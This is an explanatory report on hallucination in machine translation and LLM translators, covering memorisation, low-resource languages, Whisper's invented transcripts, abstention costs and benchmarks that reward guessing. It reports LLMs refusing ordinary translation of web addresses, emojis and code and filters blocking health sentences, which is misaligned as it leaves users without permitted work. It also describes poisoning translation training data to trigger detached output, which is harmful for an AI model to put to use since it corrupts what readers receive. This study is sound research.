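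Alexander Rush, then at Harvard, told Motherboard that a translation system learns to produce something that looks like human language "at all costs", so very strange input gets a fluent translation unconnected to it. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies pointed out that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have few translated texts, and that Google might have trained on the Bible, which exists in all three languages. Google declined to say whether it had. Its spokesperson said that nonsense input had produced nonsense output, and the example Motherboard sent to Google disappeared from the service.

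The guess about the Bible fits how a decoder works, since each new word depends on both the source and the translation so far. For an ordinary sentence, the source determines most choices, such as whether "witch" or "door" follows "the green". If the source is the word "dog" typed nineteen times and labelled as Maori, it favours no particular continuation, so the next word depends mainly on the translation so far. Once that resembles a passage from the training data, each further word of the passage becomes more probable. Repetition can start in a similar way, since a phrase that has just occurred twice is often the most likely to come next.

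Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, looked for this pattern in a Romanian–English model. One source sentence reports that the journalist Ludmila Gorbul founded a periodical in July 1996. The model's translation states that a subparagraph of an EU directive is to apply. EU legislation is a likely source of this wording because so much of it exists in both languages. After some further ordinary training, the model's translation mentioned the founding of the publication, but it opened with "Mr President" and ended with the Official Journal of the European Union.

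The trouble in that sentence may have come from a quotation mark, which was missing from the model's vocabulary. To test such triggers, Tang and colleagues inserted an unknown token into 200 sentences that the model had translated well. Quality fell steeply, most of all when the token came near the beginning, where it can affect the whole output. Inserting a common Romanian word in the same positions reduced quality less. An Estonian–English model's quality fell much less in the same test, so the weakness is not universal.

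They also used a method that gives each source word, and each word already written, a share of the credit for the next one. In good translations, a few source words tended to get most of the credit given to the source. In very bad ones, that credit was spread more evenly. The two groups overlap a good deal, and the researchers identified hallucinations only by very low human quality scores. But when they trained the model further with a penalty for scattered credit, its BLEU score on the worst sentences reached 24.5, compared with 10.7 after the same amount of ordinary training. They computed BLEU by translating the English back into Romanian and comparing it with the source. The size of the improvement suggests that scattered credit is more than a side effect of bad translation.

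### Memorised sentences

Raunak and colleagues tested the role of memorisation. They trained ten copies of a small German–English model on different random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs, then measured how much better the models translated each sentence when it had been in their training data. A large gap means the model memorised the sentence instead of learning to translate it. Many of the most memorised pairs were odd, such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

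Next they put 30 common words, one at a time, in front of each sentence. For 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences, at least one of these words turned the translation into something unrelated. The same happened to only one of 100 randomly chosen sentences. With a cruder measure of memorisation, which counted only exact matches with the human translation, the figures were 8 and 4.

Faulty training pairs determine what kind of text comes out. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the training data, about 12% of the total, in different patterns. In one version, each of 21 German sentences appeared 1,000 times, each time with a different, unrelated translation. The model then produced repetitive text for 16 of the 21. In another version, each of 21 English sentences was paired with 1,000 unrelated German ones. That model produced unrelated text for 9 of 21 German sentences it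 had never seen, and in 8 cases the output was a training sentence word for word. With English as the source, the effect was weaker, at 2 out of 21. On the ordinary test set, both German–English models scored within half a BLEU point of one trained on clean data, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

The same thing may have happened outside the laboratory. In a published set of 380 hallucinations from an older German–English model, Vasileva and Sim found "The staff were very friendly and helpful" 104 times as the translation of unrelated sentences. They suspected that the data were synthetic, but a stock line from hotel reviews repeated throughout the training pairs would produce the same pattern.

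Such faults can also spread from one model to the next, because developers often train new models on the translations of older ones. Raunak and colleagues built an automatic detector that flagged 41 suspect translations in the original human data. It flagged 120 when a model trained on those data translated the same sentences, and 688 when the model that had learned from repeated wrong translations did so.

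### A hundred language pairs

Most of this work used small models for one language pair, but Guerreiro and colleagues tested over 100 pairs with M2M-100, a family of dedicated translation models from Meta that covers 100 languages. The largest model has 12 billion parameters, and the training data contained 7.5 billion sentences. To detect hallucinations, the researchers measured how much the source contributed to each output and counted repeated phrases. They set strict thresholds to avoid false alarms, so they will have missed some hallucinations.

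For languages with little training data, all three sizes of M2M-100 hallucinated in more than 10% of translations on average. The medium-sized model hallucinated on nearly half the sentences from Romanian into Armenian and from Afrikaans into Zulu, two pairs for which it had seen few or no parallel texts. Detached output was more common in low-resource languages, while repetition dominated in other languages. The table gives the average share of hallucinations over 32 languages paired with English.

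| Model | Parameters | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| M2M-100 small | 418 million | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| M2M-100 medium | 1.2 billion | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| M2M-100 large | 12 billion | 2.5% | 3.2% |

Within the M2M-100 family, a larger model hallucinated less when translating out of English but more when translating into it. SMaLL100, the smallest model in the table, hallucinated least. It learned from the largest M2M-100 model, on a sample that gave every language pair equal weight, and has 12 encoder layers but only 3 decoder layers, where the others have 12 of each. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the shallow decoder has to rely more on the source, and their measurements of source contribution are consistent with this. Fewer hallucinations didn't necessarily mean better translations, because output can follow the source closely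 and still translate it badly.

In Tamil, more than one in eight hallucinations contained toxic language, and the same toxic sentences came up for many different sources. The researchers found these sentences, word for word, as supposed translations in the corpora behind the training data. SMaLL100 had learned some of them from its teacher model. This is direct evidence that hallucinated text can come from training data, which was missing in the case of the Somali cubits. Shared training data also explains why, when one M2M-100 model produced detached text, another was little help, while models trained on different data did better.

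M2M-100 hallucinated no more on medical text than on Wikipedia. This is somewhat surprising, because earlier studies had found that unfamiliar subjects increase hallucination, but those studies tested models trained on narrow collections, while M2M-100 was trained on many kinds of text.

The study tested its two LLMs, ChatGPT and GPT-4 as they were in the spring of 2023, only on slightly damaged input, such as text with misspellings. They almost never produced repetitive text. Their failures were mostly text in the wrong language, extra text and mistaken refusals. Nearly all of these disappeared when the researchers asked the model again, so the hallucinations were often due to chance.

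### Text for silence

A speech translation system should output nothing when the recording is silent. Many systems first transcribe the recording and then translate the transcript, so if the transcriber invents text for the silence, the translation model receives it like any other sentence. The model may translate that text perfectly, and comparing the translation with the transcript won't reveal the error.

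Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, sometimes invents text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) summarises the best-known measurement, which Koenecke and colleagues published in 2024. They used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% were explicitly harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied a false authority. Invented text was more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

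The 1% rate is for recordings of people talking, and Whisper does much worse when there is no speech. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that its large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Typical outputs were subtitle-style phrases, repeated acknowledgements, applause markers and animal noises. The subtitle phrases look like another case of a decoder falling back on its training text.

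*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) shows that adding stretches of silence to a speech recording can also make Whisper invent text. Changing the beam size or using Whisper's setting for skipping suspicious silences helped only to a limited extent. Developers have trained other models, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, so its invented text can spread in the same way as the toxic sentences from M2M-100.

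### One in three thousand, or one in three

In October 2025, Wu and colleagues from Tianjin University and Alibaba published the largest count of hallucinations by LLM translators. They had found that leading LLMs had hallucination rates close to zero on older collections, whose examples came mostly from dedicated translation models. So they built a new collection, HalloMTBench, from the failures of LLMs.

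They sampled 370,000 English sentences for each of 11 target languages, 4.07 million in total, from web text and material for the WMT translation competition. All 11 languages have plenty of training data. Four models translated every sentence: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the April 2025 version of Qwen3-Max. Three other LLMs judged each translation, and a team of five professional linguists reviewed those in which at least two of the judges found a hallucination. The final collection has 5,435 confirmed cases.

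The rate follows from a short calculation:

4 × 4,070,000 = 16,280,000 translations

16,280,000 / 5,435 ≈ 3,000

About one translation in 3,000 (0.03%) was a confirmed hallucination. This figure is best treated as a minimum, because the linguists reviewed only translations the judges had flagged. The judges agreed with the linguists on 94% to 100% of the confirmed cases, depending on the type, but this doesn't show how many hallucinations the judges missed, because similar judges had selected those cases. A few doubtful labels, like the small-arms one, could make the figure slightly too high.

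The rate differed widely between languages. Portuguese had 1,025 cases, about one in 1,400 translations, and Chinese had 51, about one in 29,000. Much of the gap arose because the models confused related languages, sometimes writing Spanish when asked for Portuguese. They also wrote Chinese when asked for Japanese, which shares many characters with it. Text in the wrong language made up about two thirds of the cases for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, while 69% of Qwen3-Max's cases were invented additions.

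The rate also varied with text length. It was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%, or one in 400. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose again for longer texts. Wu and colleagues suggest that very short texts give the model too little context to guide it, a problem that dedicated models also have.

They then gave the sentences in the finished collection to 17 LLMs. Hallucination rates ranged from 33% for GPT-4o-mini to 84% for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance. The rates are high because every sentence in the collection had already caused at least one model to hallucinate. They are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often a user will see a hallucination. GPT-4o-mini's 33% is about 1,800 sentences, or about one in 2,300 of the 4.07 million from which the researchers picked the collection. That is close to the overall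 rate. News reports often miss this distinction, and a reader who sees only the percentages could conclude that the best models hallucinate in a third of their translations.

Newer models have since replaced the four that produced the original translations, so neither figure describes current systems. The base rate also applies only to English source text and well-supported languages, so it can't be extended to gibberish, damaged text or languages the model barely covers.

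### Additions that harm and additions that help

A yes-or-no label for a whole translation works for text that is detached from the source, but it is too coarse for a sentence with two invented words. In *HAT*, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore had professional translators mark which passages were hallucinated. Their dataset, the first large one of its kind, has 350,959 annotated samples from 38 language pairs, about 8,000 to 10,000 per pair. Developers can use it to train and test tools that flag doubtful words instead of rejecting the whole sentence.

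Even with the exact words marked, someone has to decide whether they do any harm. Vasileva and Sim describe an English sentence about a threat to world peace from "its nuclear and ballistic missile program". The Dutch translation names the country as North Korea. The writer may have meant North Korea, but the sentence could also describe other countries, and in a diplomatic text the guess could cause trouble. The inventions in commercial texts are milder. In their Italian examples, a sea view became breathtaking and a large screen became large and bright, so a hotel or manufacturer could end up advertising something it never promised.

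Good translators also add words to spell out what readers of the original would know and readers of the translation might not. Translation scholars call this explicitation. Vasileva and Sim found LLMs doing the same. One model expanded "NSW" to New South Wales for Italian readers, and "A&E", the British name for a hospital emergency department, became "pronto soccorso", the Italian one. "Al's was around the corner" became a sentence about Al's shop.

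The difference is whether the source and common knowledge determine the added information. In an article about Australian planning rules, "NSW" has only one meaning. The word "its" in the missile sentence could refer to several things, and the right choice depends on text that the model may not have seen. Al's shop is in between, since Al could just as well run a bar. A strict rule against words with no counterpart in the source would remove both North Korea and the emergency department.

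It is hard to say how often LLMs add something useful. Vasileva and Sim examined 197 Italian translations that LLMs produced in 2023, and translators' comments pointed to harmful or unwarranted additions in 22 of them. A program that looks for target words without a counterpart in the source raised 59 false alarms on the same set. Only three of these were explicitation in the strict sense, and many of the others came from ordinary differences between languages, as when the English word "get" needed three words in Italian.

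## What current systems do with languages they barely know

The rate of one hallucination in 3,000 translations applies to English source text and languages with plenty of training data. Translation systems have had very little text to learn from in languages such as Dinka, from South Sudan. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), of the University of Washington, compared seven systems on such languages in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* When asked to translate into Dinka, one service offered no translation, two models often wrote that they couldn't do it, and a fourth system returned a blank for more than half the sentences. The other three produced text that scored close to zero.

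### Pandemic sentences in 36 languages

The sentences come from TICO-19, a collection that researchers created in 2020 to encourage work on languages whose speakers the pandemic might reach next. Its test set has 2,100 English sentences with human translations into each of the collection's languages. Most of the English sentences are from Wikipedia and medical papers, and about a hundred are from medical conversations. The aid group Translators without Borders chose the "priority" languages based on the requests it was getting and its partners' needs.

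Bansal and colleagues tested Google Translate and Microsoft Translator in May and June 2026, along with five LLMs: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Several of the LLMs are small, cheap versions, and the researchers switched off reasoning in both GPT-5.4 models, so the results don't show what the companies' best systems could do. The researchers prompted the LLMs for a translation "in one line without any transliterations or explanations".

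The study uses BLEU and chrF++, which has the same scale but also counts shared sequences of characters, so a word with the right stem and the wrong ending gets partial credit. Newer measures based on neural networks don't cover many of these languages and can be badly wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) had four models translate into Fongbe, a West African language with 2.3 million speakers. Qwen2.5-7B got the highest score on COMET, a neural measure, but the lowest BLEU score, 0.53.

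A system counts as usable for a language if it reaches a BLEU score of 30 and a chrF++ score of 45. It is borderline if it reaches only one and unusable if it reaches neither. The BLEU threshold is a rule of thumb from Google's documentation, which describes scores from 30 to 40 as "understandable to good". The chrF++ threshold comes from the No Language Left Behind project, which used it as a minimum for detecting toxic text.

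Bansal and colleagues call the thresholds somewhat arbitrary. Both measures penalise a correct translation that is worded differently from the human one, and BLEU scores aren't fully comparable between languages. As a check, four evaluators rated English translations from Dinka, Eritrean Tigrinya, Lingala and Hindi on a scale of 1 to 5, with 3 as the lowest usable rating. They compared each translation with the English original, presumably because they couldn't read the other languages. On a line fitted through the seven average ratings, a rating of 3 corresponded to a chrF++ score of 45.11, almost exactly the chrF++ threshold, and a BLEU score of 23.49, well below the BLEU threshold. Seven points is a small sample, and nobody checked the thresholds for translation out of English.

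A system with a passing average can still translate some sentences badly. Microsoft's translations from Lingala averaged just above both thresholds, yet the evaluators found critical errors in 7% of them and rated about a quarter unusable.

By these thresholds, each of the global and regional common languages in the set, such as French and Swahili, had at least one system usable both into and out of English. Other languages with many speakers, such as Bengali and Urdu, had a usable system into English, but most had only a borderline one out of it. About half of the priority languages had a usable system into English, but only Khmer and Lingala had one out of it. Quality also changed from year to year. Google's chrF++ score for Somali into English fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then rose to 59.4 in 2026, so a warning based on last year's test could be too strong or too weak.

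### Statements, blanks and blocked text

Nearly every system had trouble with three languages: Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde. The table shows the share of sentences for which the user got a statement that the system could not translate, a blank, or nothing because OpenAI's content filter had blocked the output.

| System | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Translator | Languages not offered | Languages not offered |
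| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Statement: Dinka 45%, Kanuri 37%, Fulfulde 4% | Statement: Dinka 62%, Kanuri 35%, Fulfulde 18% |
| GPT-4o | Statement: Dinka 24%, Kanuri 9% | Statement: Dinka 3%, Kanuri 7%. Blank: Dinka 11%, Fulfulde 4%. Filter: Kanuri 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Blank: Dinka 55%, Kanuri 79%, Fulfulde 4% | None reported |
| GPT-5.4 | None reported | Filter: Dinka 28%, Fulfulde 4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None reported | Filter: Dinka 34%, Kanuri 19%, Fulfulde 27% |
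| Google Translate | None reported | None reported |

Not all of the remaining sentences got a translation. Bansal and colleagues also treated repetition and text in the wrong language as failures, but they give no counts for either. Claude's Fulfulde version of a sentence about enzymes, for example, ends with "ko'e" repeated over and over.

Claude's statements come closest to following the codes for human translators. Although the prompt had ruled out explanations, Claude wrote in one statement that it had no reliable knowledge of Dinka and couldn't translate the line "without risking significant errors", and in another it recommended asking a Dinka speaker. GPT-4o's statement was less useful: "My apologies, but I can't provide a translation for that text." A user can't tell from this whether the problem was the language or the content.

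Neither model declined consistently. Claude declined to translate 943 of the 2,100 sentences into Dinka and attempted most or all of the others. Someone who sent it a health leaflet one sentence at a time would get a mixture of refusals and Dinka translations, and could easily assume that the model had high confidence in the translations. The study gives no scores for Claude in these languages, so it doesn't show whether the sentences Claude attempted came out any better than the rest would have.

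Gemini returned blanks only when translating out of English. Bad output is easier to catch in that direction, because a Dinka speaker would probably notice broken Dinka. When translating from Dinka into English, Gemini always produced a translation, and the reader has only fluent English to go on. Depending on the evaluator, between 38% and 60% of those translations contained critical errors.

The study doesn't explain Gemini's blanks, but it describes one cause of blanks in GPT-5.4-mini. With reasoning left on, that model used so many tokens on low-resource languages that it returned nothing. With a larger token budget, it might have produced a translation, good or bad.

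The content filter blocked sentences about health as hate speech or other forbidden content. Bansal and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter had misjudged harmless text or the models had mistranslated it into something hateful. Mistranslation is possible, since GPT-5.4-mini turned a Dinka sentence about screening patients with fever into one that calls people lazy, foolish and full of hatred. But the filter also blocked 18% of GPT-5.4's translations from Luganda, a language the model handles fairly well. Excluding the blocked sentences raises GPT-5.4's BLEU score for Luganda from 28.5 to 34.7, which moves it from borderline to usable.

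### Fluent errors

The next table shows the quality of the translations that did appear. Each cell gives the BLEU score, then the chrF++ score. For translation into English, blocked sentences count as blanks.

| Direction | Google | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Dinka | 4.48 / 25.31 | 3.15 / 20.82 | 2.96 / 19.93 | not scored |
| English to Kanuri | 5.31 / 29.94 | 3.17 / 19.32 | 4.52 / 18.83 | not scored |
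| English to Fulfulde | 3.69 / 22.31 | 4.58 / 23.96 | 4.26 / 22.23 | 4.98 / 23.80 |
| Dinka to English | 14.27 / 33.63 | 5.44 / 18.71 | 5.02 / 17.48 | 11.50 / 30.69 |
| Kanuri to English | 24.45 / 46.33 | 12.32 / 31.26 | 8.63 / 23.53 | 12.29 / 32.21 |
| Fulfulde to English | 26.38 / 47.30 | 17.02 / 35.94 | 11.85 / 27.56 | 21.31 / 42.43 |

In Google's documentation, a BLEU score below 10 means a translation is "almost useless", and every score for translation out of English is below 6. Google's translations from Kanuri and Fulfulde into English are borderline, and would count as usable under the lower BLEU threshold from the human check. A tool that withheld all translations in these languages would therefore withhold some that could help English readers.

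Some translations read perfectly well despite the low average scores. Gemini translated a Fulfulde sentence meaning "Several measures are commonly used to quantify mortality" as "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll." An aid worker following local social media would have no reason to suspect the translation, and might report that people in the area were spreading a conspiracy theory.

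Gemini also translated a Dinka sentence about antiseptic soap as a statement that some people should be killed immediately. That error is odd enough to make a reader suspicious. A more deceptive one occurred with a Kanuri sentence about Turkey seizing ventilators on their way to Spain, which Gemini translated as Turkey sending them there.

Religious themes were common, as in the Google Translate outputs of 2018. GPT-4o translated the Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as an instruction to prepare a mat for prayer. Religious texts make up much of the translated material in some of these languages. Adjovi and colleagues looked at 50 pairs from their web-collected data and found that 32% were religious. One supposed Fongbe translation was in Chinese.

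Borderline systems make such errors too. When Gemini translated a Lingala text about Pakistan's announcement that it would not evacuate its citizens from China, the translation described Pakistan launching a person into space with China.

### What it means to support a language

Bansal and colleagues counted only GPT-5.4-mini as supporting all 36 languages in both directions. Google and Microsoft publish lists of the languages they support, but LLMs have no such list for translation, so the researchers inferred support from how rarely a model failed to produce a translation. A fluent sentence about something else doesn't count as a failure. For example, GPT-5.4 translated a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance as a remark that people have ten fingers and ten toes, and this counts towards its support for Kanuri.

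By this measure, GPT-4o doesn't support translation into Dinka, because it declined too often, but GPT-5.4-mini does, with a BLEU score of 2.96. Dinka's addition to the list of supported languages may only mean that the newer model stopped declining, not that it translates better. The study gives no scores for GPT-4o into Dinka, so the two models can't be compared directly.

In the other direction, the evidence is mixed. For translation from Kanuri, the BLEU score rises from 7.25 with GPT-4o to 12.32 with GPT-5.4, but most of this gain comes from the filter, since GPT-4o scores 11.95 when the blocked sentences are excluded. For translation from Fulfulde, the score rises from 12.03 to 17.02. The filter can't explain that gain, so GPT-5.4 seems to know more Fulfulde, though its translations are still unusable.

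Newer OpenAI models also decline less often in other tasks. *HealMed* (2026) asked models medical questions in nine languages and found that GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall and 2% in Zulu, while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall. The reasons for refusing may differ from those in translation, since medical questions can trigger safety rules.

Some researchers treat willingness to translate as a measure of performance. Tereshchenko, Hämäläinen and Myroniuk (2025), in *Evaluating OpenAI GPT Models for Translation of Endangered Uralic Languages*, asked five OpenAI models to translate from Finnish into Komi-Zyrian, Moksha, Erzya and Udmurt. They rated o4-mini "Best" because it refused only 8.3% of the time, without scoring any of its translations. The refusal rates are doubtful because the test used only five sentences per language, and because the paper gives GPT-4 an overall refusal rate of 45% although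 its rate was 20% or less in every language.

A developer can define support more strictly. The technical report on *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model that runs on the user's own device, sorts languages into two tiers of support by the model's chrF++ scores for translation into and out of English. This requires test sentences, which most languages lack. In *Nsanku*, Moore, Owusu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 LLMs on 43 Ghanaian languages, 42 of which had never appeared in a major multilingual translation test. They had to use Bible verses, which the models may well have seen in training. Even so, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged a BLEU score of only 24.6, and no model's scores were both high and consistent across languages.

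The pandemic study's other questionable choice is to count a model's statement that it can't translate as a failure. This makes sense for measuring whether an aid worker can get a translation at all. But it puts Claude's advice to consult a Dinka speaker in the same category as a page of "ko'e", and below the output about fingers and toes. Most evaluations score such statements similarly, which gives developers a reason to train their models not to make them.

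### How scoring treats refusals and comments

In an earlier study, *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues at Google (2024) measured how much a model can lose by not sticking to the translation. They examined the output of eight LLMs in the 2024 WMT competition. The languages were all well supported, so few of the refusals were due to a lack of knowledge. Some models, especially Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused to translate text that seemed harmful or under copyright. Others, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large, refused web addresses, emojis and computer code, which often contain nothing to translate. Phi-3-Medium and Aya 23 sometimes returned an empty output instead of an explanation.

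Comments appeared mostly with short texts that lacked context. In 83% of these cases, the model offered several translations, usually with a note on when each would fit. This could help someone translating "I am tired" into French, but the scoring was designed for a single translation.

Automatic scoring placed Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that commented most, in the top group for only two of eight languages. When the researchers removed every text on which any model had refused or commented, less than 13% of the total, Gemini was in the top group for six. Human scoring showed a similar effect. In German, removing these texts lowered Gemini's error score from 2.20 to 1.36. The score of GPT-4, which almost never refused or commented, barely changed, from 1.58 to 1.59. The removed texts were therefore no harder for GPT-4 to translate than the others, so Gemini's refusals and comments probably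 account for most of the difference.

The human annotators had no category for such output, so they marked it as an addition, an omission or a non-translation, with penalties from 5 to 25 points. Briakou and colleagues argue that evaluations should reward useful comments. They also mention that telling a model to output only the translation works quite well. Later studies have mostly done this.

Training can have the same effect as a strict prompt. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compared how Llama 3 and a version trained further on translation data handled toxic texts in 17 languages. The further-trained version refused less often in every language. These refusals were about the texts' content, which moderators need translated. The study doesn't test whether the same training also removes statements such as Claude's about Dinka, but translation data contain no examples of them.

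### Why the models know so little

The main cause of poor translation in these languages is a shortage of text. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), of the language company RWS, tested more than 50 models on 30 languages in *M-GATE*. Each model translated English sentences into another language and back, and a panel of three LLMs compared the result with the original. Quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. English makes up 41% of the collection and Fijian 0.0001%.

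Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for traces of this shortage in the models' vocabularies. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, they split 3,000 sentences of a language into tokens and counted how many different tokens from the vocabulary appeared:

token activation rate = different tokens used / tokens in the vocabulary

For Arabic in Qwen3-4B, the rate is 2,469 / 151,669, or 1.6%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had the lowest rates in nearly all models, and translation quality dropped for pairs that included them. Across 22 language pairs, the combined rate of the two languages correlated with COMET scores at 0.47 to 0.72 for 14 of the 15 systems. Quality also tended to be lower when the two languages had very different grammar.

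The rate is only a rough guide to what a model has learned. It depends on the vocabulary and the sample sentences, so it would be the same for an untrained model. Published language shares for BLOOMZ's training data show about 185 times as much French as Gujarati, yet the rates are 2.6% and 2.3%. The rates and training shares agree better on the ranking of the ten languages tested, with a correlation of 0.77. Qian and Scherrer also stress that they found correlations, not causes. Their study did not increase a model's share of Khmer tokens to see whether its Khmer improved.

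Models that reason before they answer wrote longer reasoning when the target language had a low rate. Longer reasoning correlated with larger gains in quality over the ordinary version for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B (0.79), but with losses for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (−0.98). A developer who wanted to use long reasoning as a warning sign would therefore have to test each model separately.

Models still score much lower on low-resource languages than on others in the *M-GATE* translation test, but the gap has narrowed with successive model releases. The test includes only languages with a settled written standard, so the trend may not hold for languages with less institutional support. Translating from English into another language and back can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may recover the English from a Fijian sentence that a Fijian speaker would find wrong.

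Burkert and colleagues also asked the models whether sentences were grammatical, using examples that linguists had chosen to be difficult. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models mostly erred by accepting faulty sentences, so they have little basis for deciding when to withhold their own.

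## When no translation is better than a poor one

Before a translation tool can withhold bad translations, its developer has to decide how much risk of error to accept. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule for this in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on systems that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and can reject a doubtful input instead of guessing. The rule balances the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of giving none, and it works for translation too.

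### Comparing the costs

Let p be the probability that a translation contains a serious error, C the cost of such an error, and A the cost of withholding the translation. If a good translation costs nothing, showing the translation costs p × C on average. Withholding it costs A, whether the translation was good or bad. The tool should therefore withhold when

p × C > A, or p > A / C

A depends on what the user does when the tool abstains, such as waiting for a human translator, asking someone or going without. If that alternative is as bad as a serious error, A / C is 1 and the tool should always translate.

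Suppose a mistranslated dish on a restaurant menu costs the diner $10, because they order a meal they don't enjoy. Having no translation costs them $2 in time and awkwardness, because they have to ask the waiter. The ratio of the second cost to the first, A / C, is 2 / 10, so the tool should show any translation that is less than 20% likely to be seriously wrong.

The threshold is lower for hospital discharge instructions, which tell departing patients which medicines to take and which symptoms to watch for. Suppose a serious error on the sheet costs $10,000 on average, allowing for the many errors that somebody notices in time, and a human translation costs $50. The threshold is 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%. A 5% chance of a serious error is acceptable for the menu, where it costs 50 cents on average and asking the waiter costs $2, but on the discharge sheet it costs $500 on average, ten times the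 price of the human translation.

The stakes also depend on the reader. If the diner has a peanut allergy, a wrong translation could cost $10,000 while asking the waiter still costs $2, so the threshold drops to 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The software receives the same menu either way, so it can't work out C from the text alone.

The longer a document is, the more reliable each sentence must be. For a 30-sentence discharge sheet to have less than a 0.5% chance of containing a serious error, each sentence can have at most about a 1 in 6,000 chance of one, if errors are independent. At the rate Wu and colleagues found in well-supported languages, one hallucination per 3,000 sentences, about 1% of such sheets would contain a hallucination. Some of these would be harmless, but ordinary mistranslations and omissions would add to the errors. Under these assumptions, even a good system could exceed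 the 0.5% threshold in the languages it supports best.

### Coverage and error rate

Coverage is the share of inputs for which a system gives a translation. Lowering coverage usually leaves fewer errors among the remaining outputs but also loses some good ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on systems that abstain when their confidence is low, describes this trade-off as a curve of accuracy against coverage.

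The table gives an invented example. A system produces 1,000 translations, 100 of which contain a serious error. The software ranks them by how doubtful they seem and withholds the most doubtful ones. The last two columns apply the costs from the menu and the discharge sheet.

| Coverage | Serious errors shown | Error rate | Total cost if these are dishes | Total cost if these are discharge sheets |
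|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 90% | 60 | 6.7% | $800 | $605,000 |
| 70% | 28 | 4% | $880 | $295,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 2% | $1,100 | $125,000 |
| 0% | 0 | – | $2,000 | $50,000 |

For dishes, the best choice in the table is to withhold the most doubtful tenth. Of those 100 translations, 40% are wrong, twice the 20% threshold. Only 32 of the next 200 (16%) are wrong, so withholding them too would do more harm than good.

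For discharge sheets, the cheapest option is to withhold every machine translation and pay for 1,000 human ones. Even the half with the software's highest confidence scores has an error rate of 2%, four times the threshold. The hospital would need better machine translations, or a better way of picking out the good ones, before it could save money by showing any without review.

A perfect ranking would put all 100 bad translations first, so the system could withhold them and reach 90% coverage without showing any serious errors. With a useless ranking, the error rate would stay at 10% whatever the coverage. Rabanser measures how far real systems fall short of the perfect curve of error rate against coverage.

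The decision rule also needs good calibration, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. If software reports a 0.3% risk for sheets that are wrong 3% of the time, the hospital will hand out sheets it should have held back. A developer can correct the numbers by rescaling them, but simple rescaling leaves the sheets in the same order of risk, which is why Rabanser concludes that calibration alone can't repair a bad ranking.

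### Why guessing pays in benchmarks

The developer of a general language model rarely knows how much an error will harm a particular reader, but does know how the model scores on benchmarks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that these scores reward guessing. The paper first explains where false statements come from, and then why later training fails to remove them.

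Their account starts with pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They argue that the model would produce false statements even if all of that text were true. The proof uses the language model as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's output has an error rate at least roughly twice the classifier's, so a model that can't tell valid statements from plausible false ones will write some false ones.

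No pattern predicts birthdays, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. DeepSeek-V3, asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Translation has similar gaps. If the Dinka name of a plant appears only once in the training data, knowing the rest of the language helps little in translating it.

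After pretraining, developers train the model further and judge it by benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give credit only for a correct result, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess with only a 10% chance of being right still gains 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

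They propose a penalty for wrong answers. The benchmark states a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If q is the probability that the answer is right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer that is 95% likely to be right then scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 on average, so it is worth giving. At 80%, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so abstaining is better. For t = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2.

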